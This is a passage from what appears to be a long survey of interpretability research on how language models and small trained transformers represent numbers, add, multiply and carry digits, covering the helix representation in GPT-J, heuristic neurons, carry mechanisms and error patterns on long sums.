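Fu and colleagues also showed that a peak doesn't guarantee that a model can use the remainder. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network, and a transformer on the same text. The LSTM had the larger peak at period 10, but a probe could read a number's last digit from it no better than chance, while the same probe did well on the transformer. In the LSTM, numbers ending in 5 and numbers ending in 6 had different average positions, but individual numbers were so scattered that the groups overlapped.

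### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. None had extra training in arithmetic. GPT-J had scored 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' test, but that test used numbers up to 300. Kantamneni and Tegmark also put a short instruction before each sum, such as "Output ONLY a number", after finding that the models did significantly better with one.

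They recorded GPT-J's state after its first layer for each number from 0 to 360 and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They also found a direction in which the states for 0 to 99 lie almost on a straight line. They combined the line and the waves in one formula:

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]^{T}$$

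Here $h_a$ is the model's state at the token for the number $a$. The first of the nine values in brackets is the number itself, which gives its position along the line. The other eight form four pairs, each giving the position of a pointer on a dial. The four pointers go around once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. For 36, the list is 36, then (1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, −0.59) and (−0.64, 0.77). The fitted matrix $C$ turns these nine values into the 4,096 entries of GPT-J's state.

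With a single dial, the formula describes an ordinary helix, which goes around and moves forward at the same time. On the dial of period 10, the numbers 6, 16, 26 and 36 are at the same angle, each one turn further along than the last. Kantamneni and Tegmark's "generalized helix" has four dials that share one line.

To add two numbers, the model would turn all four dials:

| Period | Degrees per unit | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
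|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 0 | 180 | 180 | odd |
| 5 | 72 | 72 | 288 | 0 | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36 | 216 | 324 | 180 | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 129.6 | 212.4 | 342 | 95 or 195 |

In principle, the dial of period 100 could almost determine the answer by itself, with the line needed only to distinguish numbers 100 apart, such as 95 and 195. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that dial, so an error of 10 degrees would shift the answer by almost three. On the dial of period 10, they are 36 degrees apart, and the same error would not change the answer. The period-100 dial can therefore be imprecise as long as the dials with shorter periods are accurate.

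Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use dials because a line alone would have to be extremely precise. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's states for 0 to 99 and added numbers by their positions along it. The fit was excellent ($R^2 = 0.997$), but for answers below 100 this method got less than 20% of sums right, while GPT-J got more than 80%.

The choice of periods is less certain than the formula makes it look. The period of 100 was partly an assumption based on people writing numbers in base 10. The peak at period 2 appeared when the researchers analysed 360 numbers but not 361. They kept this period because it made a difference in later experiments.

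### Does GPT-J use it?

To test the helix, the researchers replaced GPT-J's real state with one built from the formula. For example, they might run the model on 71+59, overwrite the state at 71 with the helix's version of 36, and measure how much the logit of 95 (36+59) rises. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of sums at each layer.

At the best layer, the real state for the first number raised the right answer's logit by 8.34. The helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The dials without the line gave 6.83, which makes sense because numbers below 100 all have different positions on the slowest dial. The nine directions in which the states vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA), gave 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms gave 3.09.

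A formula with nine terms might fit almost anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark ran further checks. The helix still beat PCA when fitted on 80% of the numbers and tested on the other 20%. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the resulting fit had no effect on the answer. Removing the helix's directions from the state damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state. This is strong evidence that GPT-J's addition depends on the line and the dials at the position of each number.

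### Four steps, with the rotation missing

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0 to 27, adds in four steps:

1. It represents each of the two numbers as a helix at that number's own token.
2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last position.
3. The feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum, with some help from a few heads.
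4. The feed-forward blocks in layers 19 to 27, together with a few heads, turn that helix into logits for the answer.

For the second step, they found that 20 of the model's 448 attention heads account for about 84% of the effect of all the heads. Eleven of the 20 mainly carry the helices for the two numbers, five write the sum's helix to the output, and four do some of both.

The evidence for the third step is that the state at the last position closely matches the helix for the sum. At some layers, this helix, with nine terms, did better in patching than 27 PCA directions. The outputs of the feed-forward blocks fit this helix increasingly well from layer 14 to layer 18, and from layer 19 onwards they affect the answer more directly.

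Individual neurons follow the same division, with those before layer 19 depending mainly on the two separate numbers and later ones on the total. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons (4,587) were enough to solve 80% of the problems when the researchers fixed the rest at their average values. The input to each neuron was well described by a sum of periodic and linear functions of the first number, the second number and their total. Replacing the real inputs with these fitted ones kept roughly 75% of the performance.

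Nobody has found the rotation itself in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the blocks in layers 14 to 18 take in two helices and output a third, but write that they "do not know the exact mechanism" in between. They suppose that the neurons apply identities like the one for $\cos(x+y)$, but they could not isolate that calculation. The Pizza algorithm also gets from two circles to the angle of the sum, without multiplying anything, and a table of digit pairs could produce the same result. The patching results are consistent with all three, so calling GPT-J's method the "Clock algorithm" goes beyond what the experiments establish.

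Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock could be "one method of an ensemble". They note that the helix for the sum explained less in Llama 3.1 8B, the best adder of the three models, than in GPT-J or Pythia, and they suspect that Llama's multiplying neurons let it use other methods as well. Models that read numbers digit by digit, such as Gemma, must at least need extra steps to combine the digits.

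### Where the helix fits worse

The same patching test on five other tasks gave mixed results. The numbers are the largest rise in the right answer's logit at any layer of GPT-J:

| Task | Real state | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
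| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| remainder of $a$ after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix does worse than PCA on division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on the equation $x-a=0$. For division it does no better than the polynomial, which has no periodic terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J's states probably contain structure that the helix leaves out. The result for the equation is curious, because solving it only requires the model to repeat $a$.

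Multiplication is hard for any code that represents numbers as waves. Adding two numbers takes only a rotation, but there is no similarly simple operation for multiplying them, as *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) points out. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), small networks trained on modular multiplication get around this by representing each number by an exponent, so that multiplying becomes adding. With remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which leaves 5, as does 2×6=12. A language model that has to handle ordinary multiplication as well as addition can't simply rearrange its numbers in this way.

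### Answers that are off by ten

If GPT-J uses an algorithm, its mistakes need explaining. Of its wrong numerical answers to sums, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different prompt, where 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten.

An answer that is ten too low looks like a forgotten carry, which is how Brown and colleagues interpreted some of GPT-3's mistakes. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this explanation on GPT-J. A carry can be forgotten only when the last digits add up to ten or more, so if forgotten carries were the cause, most of the answers that were ten too low should have come from such sums. But these sums were no more common among those answers than among the other errors. Several hundred answers were ten too low, so a strong tendency to drop the carry would probably have shown up.

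"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" suggests that GPT-J's mistakes come from the last step of the calculation. The model's final logits rise and fall with a period of ten along the number line, so 85 and 105 also score highly when the answer is 95. The logits also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which would explain why 85 is a more common mistake than 105.

### Are rotation and heuristics the same thing?

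Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models add without an algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark, studying nearly the same models, concluded that the models use one. At least part of the disagreement comes from looking at the same neurons in two ways.

Suppose a neuron's input is $\cos(36^\circ\times(s-5))$, where $s$ is the sum, and the neuron switches on above 0.9. It is active only when the sum ends in 5, because even sums ending in 4 or 6 give just 0.81. Nikankin and colleagues' program would label it a remainder rule. With a period of 100 and an input of $\cos(3.6^\circ\times(s-95))$, the neuron would be active for sums from 88 to 102 and would look like a range rule. A researcher could describe either neuron alone as a heuristic, or together with the others as part of a dial.

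The match isn't perfect, however. The second neuron would also be active for sums from 188 to 202, because the dial repeats. Neuron 12439 in Llama 3 8B was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. If it depended only on the dials, it should also have been active between 50 and 80. Adding the line, or dials with longer periods, could remove the extra band, but the four dials alone don't explain its absence.

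Feucht and colleagues provide the most direct link between the two accounts. The 28 addition neurons they found in Llama 3.1 8B, many of which resemble remainder rules, also work together as a set of dials. Each neuron adds an arrow to a dial with a particular period, and the arrow's length depends on how active the neuron is. The arrows on one dial combine into a single arrow, whose angle gives the remainder when the sum is divided by that dial's period. For "four hours after 18:00", the combined arrow on the period-5 dial points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

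They also tested whether the angles affect the model's answers. Using probes trained only on plain sums, they changed the angles in questions about months. For example, the sum in "what month is four months after March?" is 7, so setting the angles to those of 6 should change the answer from July to June. The answers generally moved to the intended month, but the researchers had to make the new angles' signal ten times as strong as the original, so the answers probably don't depend on these angles alone.

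In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues copied the state for "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, and the model answered 14, the intermediate sum. But 114 also became more likely, and sometimes more likely than 14. The two numbers have the same position on every dial up to period 100, so those dials can't distinguish them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't track hundreds when it works on months.

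Feucht and colleagues found that in questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons responded to the first number with one of their two factors and to the second number with the other. In one neuron, the first factor was active when the starting hour was a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours to add left a remainder of 1. This neuron can be described as detecting one pair of remainders, much like Haiku's feature for 6 plus 9, or as supplying one of the products that a rotation could need to compute the sum's angle. A network may therefore carry out the rotation with a small table of digit pairs, but Feucht and colleagues didn't show that the products match the trigonometric identities. For plain sums, both factors of all 28 neurons responded to both numbers.

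Ameisen and colleagues call their account of Haiku "complementary" to Kantamneni and Tegmark's because they started from the steps of the calculation, while Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how the model stores numbers. They see the rough and exact features as two versions of the same method. Some of Haiku's features have operand plots like those of GPT-J's neurons. They also say that some of the less important features, which are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, may be by-products of a periodic code.

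Ameisen and colleagues also found important features that waves don't describe. Some respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and promote similar numbers. A feature for a leading 9 would cover 9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999, which don't repeat at regular intervals along the number line. They take such features as a sign that the helix leaves something out. No one has run both analyses on the same model and the same sums, so it is unclear how much of GPT-J's addition depends on features like these, or how much of Haiku's addition a helix could reproduce.

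## Small models trained to multiply: learning to carry, or failing to

Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-J picked up arithmetic while learning to predict text, which doesn't require a model to carry. To find out whether transformers, the network design these models share, can learn to carry, several groups have trained small ones only on arithmetic. Some learned to carry, while others with the same design got almost every answer wrong. Most of this work uses multiplication, where carrying is much harder to avoid than in addition.

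### Why multiplication is harder than addition

To multiply 36 by 59 on paper, a pupil multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other. The four partial products go into columns: 6×9 into the units, 6×5 and 3×9 into the tens, and 3×5 into the hundreds. Let $a_i$ be the digit in column $i$ of the first number and $b_j$ the digit in column $j$ of the second, with the units as column 0. The sum of column $k$ is

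$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

If $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the column to the right (0 for the units), then the column's total $\hat{c}_k$, its answer digit $c_k$ and the carry $r_k$ that it passes on are

$$\hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

The digit is the last digit of the total, and the carry is whatever stands in front of it.

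| Column of 36×59 | Partial products | Column sum | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6×9 | 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| Tens | 6×5, 3×9 | 57 | 5 | 62 | 2 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 3×5 | 15 | 6 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Thousands | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Adding two numbers puts only two digits in each column, and the carry is never more than 1. Multiplying two four-digit numbers puts four partial products in the thousands column alone, and a carry can be larger than 30. Each answer digit also depends on its own column and every column to its right, so the thousands digit depends on ten of the sixteen partial products.

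Adding up the partial products can be harder for a network than finding them. A tiny model in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) wrote out all six partial products of 983×43 correctly. It then had to add them without writing down running totals, and gave 43992 instead of 42269.

### Right at both ends, wrong in the middle

A few years ago, large language models were poor at multiplying without writing out the steps. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 100 problems of each size. It solved 60% of the problems with two three-digit numbers, 6% with two four-digit numbers and none with two five-digit numbers.

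In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included written working. Training it for far longer, which cost $50,000 for the version without written working, did not help with the larger problems.

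Many of the wrong answers were partly right, and Dziri and colleagues could predict which parts. They measured how much a set of input digits $X$ reveals about an answer digit $Y$:

$$\mathrm{RelativeIG}(Y, X) = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer digit, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. A value of 1 means $X$ fully determines the digit, and 0 means $X$ gives no information about it. The last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the product, and their first digits give a lot of information about its first digit. The models had learned both patterns.

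These patterns resemble the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the rough size of a sum and one for its last digit. Together the two paths are enough for 36+59, but a product of two four-digit numbers has up to eight digits, and the patterns help little with those in the middle. Qiu and colleagues saw this in a one-layer transformer they trained on five-digit multiplication. It always got the units digit right and got the first digit right 91% of the time, but it got most of the digits in between right only about 10% of the time, no better than guessing.

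They then tried three changes: writing the answer backwards, adding layers, and including more easy problems in the training data. No single change raised accuracy above 1.6%, but all three together raised it to 99.9%. Writing the units digit first helps because the model can then read the lower digits of its own answer when it works out a carry.

### Taking the written steps away

Another method, from Deng, Choi and Shieber's *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), first trains a model to write out the steps of a problem. For 12×34, these are 12×4=48 and 12×30=360. It then deletes the steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time, starting at the beginning, until only the problem and the answer remain. GPT-2 Small trained only on problems and answers solved 29% of four-digit multiplications and no nine-digit ones. With gradual removal, it solved 100% and 99% respectively, without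 writing any steps.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, repeated this with a network small enough to analyse. It had two layers with four attention heads each, started from random weights, and read and wrote numbers with the digits in reverse order. The researchers trained it on 80,800 four-digit problems, about one in a thousand of those possible. When they gradually removed the steps during training, it solved all 1,000 test problems. The same network, trained on the same problems with only the answers, solved fewer than 1%.

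The failing network got about 81% of individual digits right, but almost never got a whole answer right. A network with 12 layers did no better. Bai and colleagues cite a much larger model, with two billion parameters and trained specifically for arithmetic, that reached 95% accuracy.

In the successful network, the first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results for the second layer. To produce the hundreds digit of the answer, the network needs the three partial products in the hundreds column and the carry from the columns to the right. When it reads the units digit of the second number, for example, heads in the first layer combine that digit with the hundreds digit of the first number and store the result at that position. Other heads do the same for other pairs at other positions. When the network is about to write the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer read from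 the positions that hold the pairs it needs.

A head doesn't multiply, however. Bai and colleagues describe its output as a weighted sum of two digit codes,

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j$$

where $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the codes for the two digits and $\alpha$ is the share of attention that goes to the first. Each pair, such as 6 and 9, gives its own point, but a feed-forward block still has to turn that point into 54. Part of the procedure may therefore be a small table of digit products.

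The codes for the ten digits form a pentagonal prism. One direction separates even digits from odd, and each group forms a pentagon, with 3 directly across from 8 on the other pentagon because they differ by five. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same patterns, with periods 2 and 5, in GPT-J. A formula with six wave terms explained 99% of the variation in the network's final state. Six terms would explain more than half of the variation even in ten random numbers, but 99% is well above that.

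Bai and colleagues also checked whether the networks use distant digits. They changed one input digit at a time and recorded which answer digits' logits moved. The middle answer digits responded to all the input digits they depend on in the successful network, but only to some in the failing network. A probe could read the column total $\hat{c}_k$ much more accurately from the successful network, though this alone doesn't show that the network uses the total.

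During ordinary training, the failing network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the highest. Those four were the only remaining source of error, but their error stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had settled on a solution that ignores the distant digits and that small adjustments can't improve.

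To get the network out of this trap, the researchers added a second training goal. They attached a simple readout to two heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the column total at each answer digit:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^{h}-\hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong next token, $z_k^h$ is the prediction for column $k$ read out from head $h$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second goal counts. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps. So a network of this size can learn the task, but the researchers had to tell it which intermediate value to compute. They acknowledge that the fix is specific to multiplication.

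### A space before every digit

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, got a small network to multiply without giving it any intermediate values. The network uses Llama's basic design, with six layers and 4.8 million parameters. They trained it on a million four-digit multiplications, chosen so that problems with many carries were well represented. It writes each answer from the highest digit to the lowest, so it has to account for carries from columns it hasn't yet written.

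The researchers compared two ways of writing the problems. With spaces between digits, as in "5 1 7 6" for 5176, the best network got 89% of the answers entirely right. Without spaces, accuracy was 1%. Two other networks trained with spaces from different random starting points reached 80% and 78%. The version without spaces was run only once, but the gap between the two formats is much larger than the differences among the three runs with spaces.

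A transformer predicts each token from its state at the previous token. Without spaces, the network has to use its state at each answer digit both to represent that digit and to compute the next one. A space carries no digit, so the network can use its state there to compute the next digit. Satariyan and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for the improvement, but they haven't tested it against others. The spaces also give the network extra positions for computation, and may help it line up the columns.

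The network learned the outermost digits first and the two middle ones last. The researchers attribute this to the number of digit pairs in each column, which is one at either end and four at the thousands. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, saw a similar order when small transformers learned to multiply long numbers by a single digit. The units digit came early, and the others followed from the highest downwards. They suggest that networks first learn the strongest statistical links between input and answer, whatever the order of the written method. Learning to multiply is therefore not good evidence that a network has learned the school method.

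### A ring that holds the carry

Satariyan and colleagues looked for the carry in the network's state at the space just before each answer digit. After the fourth layer, the states for the thousands digit lie on a ring, ordered by the carry into that column. The states of a problem with no carries all sit on a small part of the ring, while those of problems with many different carries fill most of it. After the last layer, the states are grouped by answer digit, so the network has apparently used the carry by then.

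The network could form a ring without using it, so the researchers tested it by patching. Suppose the thousands column of a problem sums to 57 and receives a carry of 10, making the total 67 and the digit 7. They looked for a second problem in which the same column sums to 57 but receives a carry of 5, making the total 62 and the digit 2. Then they copied the state at the space before the thousands digit from the second problem into the first. If the later layers take the carry from that position, the predicted digit should change from 7 to 2.

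It did so in 46% of cases when they copied the state after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Copying the state at any other position after these layers had almost no effect. The column sums had to be matched. In a similar test on the next column, copying an average state from unmatched problems with the other carry produced the expected digit only about 10% of the time, compared with 85–95% for matched pairs.

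The researchers also varied the difference between the two carries. In two of the trained networks, the thousands digit shifted by the right amount in 95–100% of cases. This makes it unlikely that the patch merely disturbs the network.

For the next three columns to the left, the copied state changed the digit only some of the time. The carry into the ten-thousands column first appears at the space before the hundred-thousands digit. The network writes that digit first, and getting it right requires the same carry. The carry begins to appear at the space before the ten-thousands digit only later. It evidently moves between positions, but the researchers haven't identified the attention heads that move it.

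Because the matched problems have the same column sum, the test can't separate the carry from the column total. The copied state might hold the carry, 5, or the total, 62, and either would produce the digit 2. Bai and colleagues' probe measured the total, which is enough to determine both the digit and the next carry. Testing pairs with different column sums could distinguish the carry from the total. The ring is better evidence for the carry, but the detailed picture comes from a single trained network.

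The remaining mistakes are mostly in the two middle digits, and the wrong digit is nearly always too high or too low by one. A carry that is off by one would cause this, as would a slight error in the angle that encodes the digit, since neighbouring digits are also neighbours on a circle. In the thousands column, such a mistake changes the product by 1,000 but leaves the other digits correct.

### Carrying in small addition models

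Researchers have traced the carry in more detail in networks trained to add. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found that a one-layer network splits the work in each column into tasks such as adding two digits, detecting a carry and detecting a sum of exactly 9. It failed when a carry had to pass through several columns, as in 445+555. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, then trained networks of two or three layers, with extra training examples of such cases. For each column, these networks work out whether the digits certainly carry, certainly don't, or add up to 9, in which case the columns to the right decide. In 555+448, the tens and hundreds both add up to 9, so the carry from 5+8 in the units passes through them and makes the first digit of 1003 a 1. All 27 highly accurate networks that had learned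 addition contained the parts this method needs. In the four networks the researchers studied most closely, changing only the carry that decides a digit changed exactly that digit.

### Procedures for problems of one size

The two multiplication studies tested their networks only on four-digit numbers, so it is unclear whether the learned procedures would work on longer ones. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, describes a network that does work on longer numbers. It is a cellular automaton, which repeatedly applies one small rule to every cell of a grid. The network has only 321 parameters and was trained on binary numbers of up to six digits, but it correctly multiplied every sampled pair of numbers up to 4,096 binary digits long.

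Wei concludes that multiplication isn't inherently hard for networks and attributes the difficulty to the transformer and to writing the digits in a single line. But the grid already contains all the partial products when the network starts, and training showed it the correct next state at each step. The network could also repeat its rule as often as necessary, more than 4,000 times for the longest numbers, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token. Transformers that Wei trained on the same grid failed on larger sizes. A single forward pass can thus compute a carry without implementing a method that works for numbers of any length.

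### Why Llama can use heuristics when a small network carries

Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 uses partial rules rather than a single procedure, even for multiplication. Satariyan and colleagues consider their own results compatible with this because, they argue, large language models learned from data that never required systematic carrying, in a format that had no separate position for the carry.

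This explanation is reasonable, and the small networks support part of it. They show that a transformer can represent a carry and use it, so the basic design can't be why Llama relies on heuristics. Training must account for much of the difference. But the small networks also have only one task to learn, and they read every digit separately. Llama 3 has whole-number tokens, so it has no digit positions to carry between. None of these studies trained a large language model on separated digits and checked whether it learned to carry instead of using heuristics.

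Some large models may carry. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that small addition networks add the digits in their first layer, then determine which columns need a carry and add it in the second. Kruthoff reports "suggestive evidence" of the same division of work in three language models with seven billion parameters each.

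## Long sums: where correct answers stop and what the errors show

Studies of Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-J mostly covered sums with short answers that the model produces in a single step. The model writes longer answers from left to right, one token per forward pass, so a digit can depend on a carry from columns whose answer digits the model hasn't written yet.

A system that reliably follows column addition should add 30-digit numbers as well as 3-digit ones. If it occasionally slips, the errors should fall on all kinds of columns. A system that relies on partial rules using only nearby digits should instead fail where a carry depends on distant digits. In 147+255, for example, the tens add up to 9, so whether a 1 carries into the hundreds depends on the units. With random digits, a column adds up to 9 one time in ten. About one answer digit in ten therefore depends on digits beyond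 the next column to the right, and about one in a hundred depends on digits beyond the next two.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, February 2026) tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on sums of two numbers with 1 to 100 digits, using 100 random problems for each length. The prompt asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% for nearly every model as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a fair number of mistakes at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually calculated the sum in Python, though it sometimes skipped the tool or miscopied its result.

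The newest models in the test date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the accuracy figures may be out of date. Some of the models, such as GPT-5, can write hidden working before they answer, so the test doesn't isolate what happens in a single pass. The kinds of mistakes are more informative, and the researchers defined two of them precisely enough for a program to find.

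In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had been shifted sideways. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. If the first number is shifted one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. The program counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. Such a match would rarely happen by chance.

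In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is one too high and the column to its right adds up to exactly 9 (for example, answering 10+19 with 39), or it is one too low and that column adds up to exactly 10 (for example, answering 11+19 with 20).

| Model | Developer | Errors that are misalignments or close carries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 87.9% |
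| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 55.6% |

Claude's mistakes were mostly close carries, while those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were mostly misalignments. Tokenization explains part of the misalignment. GPT-5 reads long numbers in groups of three digits from the left, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. Claude and GPT-4o, which also appear to read digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places. But the models that read each digit separately made more misalignment errors overall, usually by a single place, so grouping can't be the only cause. Misalignment errors are weak evidence of how a model adds, because even column addition gives the wrong answer if the columns don't line up.

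The models made carrying mistakes much more often when a column added up to 9 or 10 than at other totals. A pupil who forgets to carry might do so as easily at 16 as at 10. We would expect the models' pattern if they decide whether to carry by estimating the size of the columns to the right, since 9 and 10 are easy to confuse. The wrong answers alone would not have shown this. Brown and colleagues took GPT-3's failure to carry a 1 as a sign of calculation, but they didn't report which column totals caused the failures.

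Bie and colleagues also asked whether one close carry error makes another more likely. If a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a sum with $n$ of them right with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

About a fifth of columns produce a close carry, so a sum of two 75-digit numbers contains about 15. A model that is wrong on 5% of them would get 46% of such sums right. The researchers selected problems with exactly 15 close carries, estimated $p$ for each model, and compared the position of the first mistake with the formula's prediction. The match was often close, and best for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry.

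This result complicates the prediction that a general procedure would work at any length. A person who adds column by column and gets 1% of the columns wrong would get only about 37% of 100-digit sums right. Falling accuracy is therefore weak evidence against a procedure, and the clustering of mistakes around 9 and 10 is much better evidence that the models don't carry the way a pupil does.

### Looking one column ahead

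One explanation is that models check only the next column. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested this by giving Mistral 7B, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B sums of 2 to 11 three-digit numbers. Accuracy dropped steeply as the number of addends increased.

The proposed rule works as follows. To write a digit, the model adds up the digits in the column to the right, giving a total $t$. It doesn't work out what that column receives from further right, so the carry $c$ could be anything between the values for the smallest and the largest possible incoming carry. The rule takes one of the two at random:

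$$c \in \left\{\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \frac{t+c_{\max}}{10}\right\rfloor\right\}$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the largest carry a column can receive, which is 1 when adding two numbers and 3 when adding four. If both values are the same, the rule always gives the right carry.

The sum 186+261+198+256 shows how the rule can fail. The tens digits add up to 8+6+9+5=28. They carry 2 into the hundreds if the units carry nothing, but 3 if the units carry the maximum of 3, which brings the tens to 31. The hundreds digits add up to 6, so the answer could start with 8 or 9, and the rule can't determine which. The units add up to 21 and carry 2, which brings the tens to 30, so the correct answer is 901. A model that ignored the units and guessed between 8 and 9 would start with 8 half the time.

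When adding two numbers, the rule requires a guess only if the next column adds up to 9. With four numbers, it requires a guess for nine of the 37 possible totals (7–9, 17–19 and 27–29). The rule therefore predicts that models get worse as they add more numbers, even if the numbers stay the same length.

Several results support this rule. When Mistral and Gemma were about to write the hundreds digit, probes could read the answer's units digit from their states less than 24% of the time, but did notably better on the tens digit. Both models struggled with two-number sums whose tens digits add up to 9, and mostly succeeded when the tens digits alone determined the carry. The researchers also identified a pathway that passes on information about carries from the next column, and checked its role by intervening on it. On sums of many numbers, the first-digit accuracy predicted by the rule was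 close to the best the models achieved.

When a model got the first digit of a sum wrong, it tended to change later digits too. For 246+155, which is 401, a model that wrongly started with 3 tended to write 391, whereas changing only the first digit would have given 301. For 256+142, which is 398, a model that wrongly started with 4 tended to write 400 rather than 498. The later digits apparently depend on what the model has already written as well as on the columns, and they keep the answer roughly the right size.

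The rule fits two-number sums less well than Baeumel and colleagues suggest. They predict that it gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time, because they treat the 19 possible totals of the tens digits as equally likely and the rule must guess for only one of them. But ten of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9, so the rule should guess in about 10% of sums and be wrong in about 5%. Mistral's 94% is close to that, but the larger Gemma 2 model got 98.8% right without a solved example in the prompt. It can't have guessed at random on most of the sums whose tens add up to 9. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that this model tends to add the carry when it is unsure, but always carrying would still be wrong in about half of those cases. The model probably also uses some information from the units.

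### A carry that can be almost 1

A different account allows for that. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, using all the columns to the right but with some error. They call the exact quantity the carry potential:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The carry is the whole-number part of $\Phi$. For the hundreds digit of 123+392+136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so $\Phi$ is 1.4+0.11=1.51 and the carry is 1.

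If the model's estimate is $\Phi$ plus random noise, it should go wrong mostly when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number. For 147+255, $\Phi$ is 0.9+0.12=1.02, so a small error could push the estimate below 1 and make the model miss the carry. For 140+250, $\Phi$ is 0.90, so only a larger error would change the carry. A model using the one-column rule has to guess in both sums, but one using the noisy estimate should do much better on the second. This may explain how a model could get most of the awkward sums right.

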